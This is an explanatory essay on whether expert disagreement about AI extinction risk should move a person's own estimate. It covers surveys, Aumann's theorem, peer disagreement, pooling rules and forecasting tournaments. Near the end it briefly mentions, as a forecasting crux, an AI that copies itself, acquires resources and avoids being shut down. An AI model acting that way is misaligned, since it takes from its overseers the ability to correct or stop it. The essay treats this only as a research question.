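# Should expert disagreement about AI doom move your own estimate toward the middle?

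## How far apart the estimates are, and what moderating one means

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could destroy humanity, and many of them state their view as a percentage. This number is informally called p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, believes it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Anyone who settles on a p(doom) will therefore disagree with some well-informed people, and has to decide whether to move toward their estimates.

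In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award for work on deep learning, described moderating his own estimate. He put the existential threat at above 50 percent, but said he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He considered 10 to 20 percent a plausible number that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know."

Hinton had given two credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The figure above 50 percent was his independent impression, the credence a person reaches from the arguments and evidence without counting other people's beliefs as evidence. The 10 to 20 percent was his overall view, the credence a person holds after counting those beliefs too. He moved from the first to the second by deference, which means moving one's credence toward someone else's because of who holds it, not because of the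 arguments given. Epistemic modesty is the policy of deferring so that one's own impression gets little or no more weight than those of equally or better qualified people.

Hinton published no formula, but a rough calculation shows how much weight he may have given his own impression. Suppose he took a weighted average of his own 50 percent and a typical colleague's 5 percent, the median in the largest survey described below. He would arrive at 10 percent by giving his own impression a weight of one ninth, and at 20 percent by giving it a weight of one third. If his acquaintances were more worried than that, he gave his own impression even less weight.

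Hinton's two figures now circulate separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives only the figure above 50 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, gives only the 10 to 20 percent. Both quote him accurately, but readers of the first will take him for a pessimist and readers of the second for a fairly ordinary worried researcher. The lower figure also already takes account of his colleagues' views, so a list of expert estimates that includes both it and theirs counts their views twice.

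In 2026 Hinton kept to the lower figure but said the danger was closer. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September he called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate and 1 percent a silly one, and said nobody really knows how to work it out, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026, in Chinese). He had once expected any catastrophe to be 30 to 50 years off, and now thought ten years or less was possible. In October he repeated 10 to 20 percent, over the coming decades, to the *Guardian*. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the number unscientific, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). That reply leaves some doubt about whether 10 to 20 percent is the credence Hinton would bet on or a number he thinks is useful for getting the point across.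 Only a credence he would bet on would be an overall view in the sense used here.

### What machine learning researchers answer

The best evidence on the wider field comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. The group wrote to everyone it could reach, at 18,459 working addresses, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

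Nearly all respondents answered a general question. They had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three more direct questions at random. The last column of the table comes from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

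| Outcome in the question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
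| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the second question, the mean (16 percent) is three times the median (5 percent) because a minority gave very high estimates. Someone who decides to move toward "the experts" first has to choose between these two figures.

The third question shows how much wording can matter. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Chance is a poor explanation, since the gap between the two means is more than two and a half times its standard error. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

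A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when Karger's team asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace doubts that this undermines the AI researchers' answers. She argues that nobody whose real guess is one in a million would round it to 5 percent, and notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

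The response rate draws the most criticism. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who see little risk had not opened the survey. Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends on the people with the highest estimates.

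These figures are now three years old. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the share giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. (The book's website cites the 48 percent figure.) AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". Researchers may have become more pessimistic since 2023. That year, about 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differ too much for the comparison to be more than a hint.

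### What people who work on the risk answer

People who seek out the subject give higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event, on a question adapted from the second one in the table. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box.

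Professionals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, show the same tendency. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median answer was 30 percent. This is not an estimate of extinction risk, because the future could lose most of its value without anyone dying.

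The reviews of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith come closer to a controlled comparison. Carlsmith broke the danger from power-seeking AI into a chain of premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to above 10 percent. His reviewers worked from the same report, with the same definitions and the same 2070 deadline, yet two of their estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent, while Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more than 75 percent.

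In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird started a public database of existential risk estimates that records what each estimate refers to. It includes some older figures. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction through superintelligent AI by 2100, and in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI over the coming century at 10 percent. So people were giving estimates of 5 to 10 percent well before ChatGPT. The database can only include estimates from people willing to give a number, and sceptics often decline.

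More recent estimates from people at AI companies start at about the same level but usually cover a shorter period. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, Axios reported. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the odds of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025, many of them junior AI professionals, gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of more than 10 percent. The comparable share among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was 38 percent.

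Confident outliers remain on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's other author, is close to certain of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. In 2022, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 among superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, was 0.38 percent. Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

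### How much of the spread is verbal

Some of these people disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because they are answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method for training AI models on human feedback, gave two figures, either of which a journalist could quote as his p(doom). He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future in that time at 46 percent.

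News reports still conflate loss of control with extinction. In September 2026 Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which Chivers (2026) reported under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Axios quoted Christiano as saying that if humanity permanently loses control "then most people could die". Grace concedes a similar ambiguity in the survey data. She cannot tell how much of the respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and some of their written comments suggest that the share is low.

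The word "catastrophic" can cover a much wider range of outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to each have a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. It counts more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. The covid-19 pandemic passed both thresholds, though few people would call it doom.

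The estimates also cover different periods. Huang's estimate of zero by 2030 is compatible with a large p(doom) for the century, and Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade is a much stronger claim than 10 percent over a hundred years.

Estimates can also differ because of hidden conditions. Two people might both think that superintelligence, if built, would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but one thinks it 80 percent likely that someone builds it this century and the other 10 percent. If we ignore other routes to disaster, their p(doom)s for the century are 40 and 5 percent, although they agree about how dangerous the technology is. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* points to another hidden condition, the response of society. Two people may both give high estimates, one because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think people could prevent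 it but won't.

Clearing all this up would narrow the range, but most of the disagreement at the extremes would remain, because it is about the world rather than the question. Christiano's probabilities for his two outcomes differ by a factor of a little over two, as do the highest and lowest averages in the AI Impacts table. Among researchers who answered the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. Carlsmith's reviewers used the same definition and date, and their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

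The effect of moderating an estimate depends on where a person starts. A pessimist at 90 percent who moved all the way to the median researcher's 5 percent would go from expecting catastrophe to expecting survival. A sceptic at one in a million who moved to the same place would multiply their estimate by 50,000, and would have to treat as a serious danger something they had thought not worth planning for. A newcomer has no independent impression to moderate and can only choose whom to believe, and the researchers' 5 percent is far from the 30 percent of Bensinger's respondents. All three first need to know whether the mere fact that someone else holds a different estimate is a reason to change their own, and if so, by how much.

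## Why disagreement counts as evidence, and how to combine the numbers

Another person's estimate is evidence about what they know. If a colleague who has studied AI risk puts the chance of doom at 5 percent and you put it at 50, they may have noticed something you missed or made a mistake you avoided, and at first you can't tell which. The argument for moving your estimate toward the middle builds on this idea, and its most precise version comes from game theory.

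### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that their credences differ. A prior is the set of credences a person would hold before receiving any information of their own. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If they trust each other, telling each other their credences is enough to make those credences common knowledge.

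To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Clara's credence is 50 percent and Ben's is 5 percent. Clara's private information varies across the situations compatible with their common knowledge, but her credence is 50 percent in every one, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. So her prior puts the probability across all these situations at 50 percent. By the same reasoning, Ben's prior puts it at 5 percent. But they have the same prior, so the two figures have to match.

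Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

Under the theorem, people who share their estimates can end up outside the range of their original numbers, as an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney shows. Someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to you and the other to a friend, and asks you both for the probability that both landed heads. You each see heads and say 50 percent. Anyone who saw tails would have said zero, so once you hear each other's answers, you both move to 100 percent, even though you already agreed.

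How much someone else's estimate should move yours depends largely on whether you share a prior. Aumann reported the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was unsure of this, because people who respect each other's opinions plainly do disagree. He thought reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

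With AI risk, it is often hard to tell whether people disagree because they have different information or because they started from different assumptions. An engineer who has watched models misbehave in tests has information that a philosopher lacks and should want. But two people who have read the same papers may still differ about how likely any new technology is to end the world, before they consider its details. If that is their whole disagreement, neither learns anything new about AI from hearing the other's estimate.

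### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

*Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Tyler Cowen and Hanson (2004), reviews Aumann's assumptions and concludes that most of them can be dropped. People need not be certain that they heard each other correctly or that the other is sincere. If they give such doubts only a small probability, their credences can differ only by a small amount. They need not be perfect reasoners either, as long as each has a "rational core" that treats the rest of their mind as a source of biased reports and corrects for the bias. But the result fails without common priors.

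Economists and philosophers dispute which differences in priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson asked an easier question: do people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others? They concluded that people mostly do not. People readily criticise self-serving beliefs in others, yet tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than whoever they are arguing with. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson therefore call most persistent disagreement "dishonest", in the special sense that people fall short of their own standards. These people are usually deceiving themselves about how much they care about the truth, rather than lying.

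Cowen and Hanson also describe a test anyone can apply. If you are using all the information in another person's opinion, you should not be able to predict whether their next estimate will be above or below the one you just gave. People who argue about p(doom) fail this test badly. Hinton can be quite sure that LeCun's next estimate will be lower than his own, and LeCun can be equally sure that Hinton's will be higher.

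In theory, lack of time to talk is a poor excuse for continuing to disagree. Cowen and Hanson cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He showed that two ideal reasoners with a common prior will probably agree to within 10 percentage points after exchanging about a thousand bits, roughly the information in one typed sentence.

This argument gives better grounds for thinking that something has gone wrong than for deciding who should change their estimate. Cowen and Hanson admit that they have "no general recipe", and that there are "many ways to define middle". Economists also haven't settled whether a flaw is needed to explain differing beliefs. In *Rational Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026) propose a framework in which people disagree and any one of them may hold the objectively correct belief.

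Hanson had such a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. From June to December 2008, they argued on the blog they shared about whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would quickly gain control of much of the world. They did not converge, although both knew the theory well and Yudkowsky had commented on Cowen and Hanson's paper.

"The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky's essay in his collected debate with Hanson, argues that two people can still disagree after sharing their estimates if they differ about whose judgment to trust. Suppose your evidence makes it 80 percent likely that a fair coin landed heads. You say so, and someone with evidence of their own replies "25 percent". If they took your 80 percent at face value, their answer already includes your evidence, and you should adopt it. But they may have thought you overconfident and counted your evidence at half strength,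 as odds of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If you think they were wrong to do that, you will restore the full strength and arrive at 40 percent. To settle the matter, the two of you would have to agree on how far each can be trusted, and Yudkowsky thought such arguments soon descend into speculation about the other person's psychology.

They held a rematch in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He thought the result probably reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* observes that the two never really resolved their disagreement. Hanson has since softened on the general question, and in *On Disagreement, Again* he adopts "a mixed intermediate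 position" between the formal theory and the arguments against it.

### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers usually start with a simpler case, in which two people have shared all their reasons and still disagree. The two are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and likely to be right. Conciliationism is the view that each must move toward the other's answer. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident in their own figure just because it is theirs.

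Adam Elga made the idea precise with the equal weight view. Before you know what the other person thinks, you can estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right if you disagree. For a peer, that probability is one half, and discovering that you do disagree is no reason to raise it.

Thomas Kelly defends steadfastness, the view that you may sometimes keep your credence despite a peer's disagreement. Suppose you and a peer study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20 percent. You read it correctly and say 20, but your peer misreads it and says 80. If you both give the two opinions equal weight, you both move to 50 percent, as though the evidence no longer mattered. On Kelly's later "total evidence view", a peer's opinion counts as one more piece of evidence alongside the original evidence, so the person who read the original evidence correctly should usually move less. Conciliationists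 reply that reading the evidence correctly feels just like misreading it. Kelly may well be right about what the evidence supports, but his view gives little practical help to someone deciding whether to trust their own p(doom).

Deciding who is a peer is harder for AI doom than for a restaurant bill. Elga discussed a similar difficulty with abortion. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither has reason to consider the other equally likely to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view does not require them to split the difference.

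The dispute about AI is tangled in the same way. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander named six questions that separate optimists from pessimists. They include how soon AI systems will pursue coherent goals, whether AIs would side with each other against humans, how easily people could check an AI's solution to the safety problem, and whether progress will come in a sudden jump. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90 percent and someone who puts it at 1 percent probably disagree about most of these questions, so by Elga's reasoning, neither has to treat the other as a peer.

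This makes disagreement rather easy to dismiss. If Yampolskiy may ignore LeCun because he thinks LeCun is wrong about all the linked questions, LeCun may ignore Yampolskiy for the same reason, and each will be left with peers who already agree with him. Christensen argues that you should judge the other person's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. But once you set aside all the linked questions, you may have little to go on besides general intelligence, time spent on the subject and perhaps a forecasting record. These may not show that the other person is your peer, but they don't show that you are the better judge either.

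### Modesty applied to AI risk

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, defended a very strong form of epistemic modesty. He argued that your own conviction should nearly always weigh no more in your overall view than that of one other peer. In his main argument, he imagines an outsider, Oliver, who hears that two peers have credences of 80 and 40 percent and knows nothing else about the question. Oliver has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 60. If they repeated this with thousands of questions, Oliver's errors would on average be smaller than the peers'. Lewis concludes that the peers should average their credences too. They know more than Oliver does about the reasons, but their credences already reflect those reasons.

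Lewis adds a statistical argument. When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their errors partly cancel. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so with 100 people it is a tenth of one person's typical error. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging eight guesses reduces the typical error by only a quarter, and adding more people can never reduce it by as much as a third. People who estimate p(doom) read the same few books and often know each other, so their errors are surely correlated to some extent.

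Lewis advises finding the relevant experts, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they do not. He accepts that most philosophers who study disagreement reject modesty this strong, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He responds by exempting the rule from itself, which he admits is inelegant.

In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research was largely about estimating the risk from AI, shows the result of following this advice. He put the probability of AI matching or exceeding humans at key tasks within 10 to 40 years between 5 and 95 percent, and the probability that such AI would then cause a permanent catastrophe between 0.1 and 95 percent. Multiplying the two lower figures gives 0.005 percent and multiplying the two upper ones gives about 90 percent, which covers nearly the whole range of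 published estimates.

Englander distrusted his own impression because many people who were at least as clever and had thought about the subject for longer disagreed with him, and because his view kept changing with whatever he was reading. But he was also unsure whom to defer to. Safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, while many sceptics plainly had not considered the arguments they dismissed. He gave most weight to experts who had clearly considered the case against their own position, and little to agreement among close associates, such as Yudkowsky and one of his colleagues. He also looked for concessions, and raised his upper bounds partly because many sceptics seemed to grant much of what the worried side claims. Weighing experts this way takes a good deal of judgement about AI, which deferring to experts was supposed to make unnecessary.

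Deference also makes the numbers less informative. In an example from Lewis, Adam's impression is 80 percent, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40. The average is 53 percent. If Beatrice first moves halfway to Adam and announces 60, Charlie then averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. If a whole field behaves like this, a few early opinions can produce an apparent consensus.

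Lewis recommends keeping the two credences apart and publishing the independent impression, because that is the one other people can safely combine. Few people do this, though Hinton has given both of his figures. None of the survey questions in the table above includes an instruction to leave out colleagues' opinions, so nobody knows how much of the 5 percent median is independent judgement.

### Different rules, different middles

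Suppose now that you have decided to moderate, know whom to count, and have their independent impressions. You still need a pooling rule, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. The simplest is the arithmetic mean:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Its main rival is the geometric mean of odds. You convert each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and convert back:

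O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O)

The two rules give similar answers for moderate estimates but can differ greatly for extreme ones. For estimates of 0.00002 percent and 75 percent, roughly those of two of Carlsmith's reviewers, the arithmetic mean is 37.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 0.08 percent.

A longer list gives less dramatic results. Alexander's essay opens with eight estimates from people and groups who take the risk seriously:

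- Scott Aaronson, 2 percent
- the philosopher Will MacAskill, 3 percent
- the median machine learning researcher, 5 to 10 percent
- Paul Christiano, 10 to 20 percent
- the average person working on AI alignment, about 30 percent
- the forecaster Eli Lifland, 35 percent
- Holden Karnofsky, 50 percent, on a somewhat different question
- Yudkowsky, above 90 percent

Alexander's own estimate was about 33 percent. The table uses the midpoint of each range and 90 percent for Yudkowsky, and it includes slight variations of the list.

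| Estimates pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight on Alexander's list | 29.1% | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| The same, with Yudkowsky at 99% | 30.2% | 25.7% | 22.5% |
| The eight and a sceptic at 0.01% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 15% |
| The eight and a sceptic at 0.0001% | 25.8% | 6.0% | 15% |

Adding one sceptic halves the geometric mean but lowers the arithmetic mean by only about three percentage points. If that sceptic then becomes a hundred times more confident, the arithmetic mean doesn't noticeably change.

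Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who studies trends in AI, objected in a series of forum posts in 2021 that the arithmetic mean nearly ignores differences between very small probabilities. Going from one in ten thousand to one in a million changes the odds by a factor of 100, about as much as going from 50 to 99 percent. Both steps require about equally strong evidence, so a rule that ignores one of them throws information away. Sevilla also reported that the geometric mean of odds had done better on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is useful evidence, but mostly about questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can score forecasts of human extinction that way.

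The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two people estimate 10 and 50 percent, and both then learn something that triples the odds. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, they get 56 percent if they pool first and 50 percent if they update first. With the geometric mean of odds, they get 50 percent either way.

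Defenders of the arithmetic mean instead suppose that exactly one of the eight people on the list has the right model of the world, and that each is equally likely to be that person. The laws of probability then require the arithmetic mean. Yudkowsky's one-in-eight chance of being right contributes 11 percentage points to the average, however confident the other seven are. With the arithmetic mean, you can also pool people's estimates of extinction, pool their estimates of permanent disempowerment without extinction, and add the two results to get the same answer as pooling their totals. The geometric mean of odds does not guarantee this.

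Another problem with the geometric rule is that one answer of exactly zero brings the pooled figure to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Very small answers have nearly the same effect, and they may be the least trustworthy ones people give, since in Karger's study they depended heavily on the format of the question. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but it can still jump when the list is short, as it does here from 22.5 to 15 percent.

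People disagree about p(doom) partly because they have incompatible pictures of how AI will develop, and partly because each has weighed a somewhat different part of the evidence. The arithmetic mean seems better for the first kind of disagreement, and the geometric mean for the second.

### When the answer lies outside the range

All three rules give a result somewhere between the lowest and the highest estimate. Independent evidence can justify going beyond that range, as it did with Finney's coins. Suppose two people both start at 10 percent, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each ends up at 25 percent. Any average of their estimates is also 25 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would triple the odds twice and arrive at 50. In general, if the shared starting odds are o₀ and each person's evidence is independent of the others', the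 combined odds are:

O = o₀ × (o₁ / o₀) × (o₂ / o₀) × … × (oₙ / o₀)

Forecasters use a milder version of this idea called extremising. They raise the odds of a pooled figure to a power greater than one, which moves the figure away from 50 percent. With a power of 1.5, the 20.4 percent from Alexander's list becomes 11.5 percent.

But the correct direction depends on where people started. If the two people at 25 percent had both begun at 50 instead of 10, each would have found evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined estimate should be 10 percent. People don't agree on a starting point for AI doom. Someone who thinks of it as one more speculative disaster will start very low, while someone who thinks first of what happens to a species when a more intelligent one arrives may start high.

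When the formula is applied in full to the eight estimates, the result depends heavily on the starting point. It gives a p(doom) of 99.99 percent if you start at 5 percent, and 0.002 percent if you start at 50 percent. Neither figure is credible, because these people have read one another's work and argued with one another for years. The list also counts Yudkowsky and Christiano twice, since both worked on alignment and so belong to the group whose average is 30 percent. The less new evidence each person brings, the closer the answer should stay to an ordinary average.

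## Whose estimates should count

Adding one confident sceptic to Alexander's list halved one of the pooled estimates, so anyone who defers to experts has to choose carefully whom to include. The obvious candidates are people with a record of good forecasts, people who build AI systems and people who study the danger.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared two of these groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, 32 of whom specialised in AI.

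Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read the reasoning of another team. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

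Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming human-level AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

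The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of this disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, rather than how quickly it would develop. The evidence is in the last row, which comes from a survey after the tournament. Without that row's assumption, the median among respondents was 0.225 percent for superforecasters and 2 percent for experts. With it, both medians rose, but the experts' was still six times as high.

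Months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Some participants blamed the format, since people were tired by the time the experts and superforecasters met, and they had to argue in slow written threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also had closer ties to the people who first popularised the risk. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety.

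Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seemed to favour the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts on it because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may show how well they know their colleagues.

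### Who turned out to be more accurate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

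This is a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, since most of that disagreement remained when both groups assumed human-level AI. Experts may also just expect rapid progress in whatever they study. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

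Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk. So the tournament offers very little help to someone who wants to set their p(doom) by copying the best forecasters. It offers some support for averaging, because the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median forecast did not clearly beat a simple formula that extended existing trends, and there is no such trend for extinction.

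### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study is also relevant to a suspicion Alexander voiced in July 2023, that many tournament participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk and could hardly absorb it while also answering a dozen other questions.

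The study's 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Participants had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

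The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Arguments may not have caused even this much movement, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public were reacting more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap at the end, when the most worried sceptic was at 2 percent and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4 percent.

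Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for the disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Alexander's suspicion may still be partly right, since a person can summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. If no group reports such a finding, the answer won't be known until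 2030.

The effect is small partly because your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Someone at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly strong crux with a sceptic at 1 percent who thinks a question has a 20 percent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would move this person to 3.4 percent and a "no" to 0.4 percent, both far below the concerned group's estimates.

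Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides agreed on much about the long run. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that at least one of a set of very bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But they differed enormously about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

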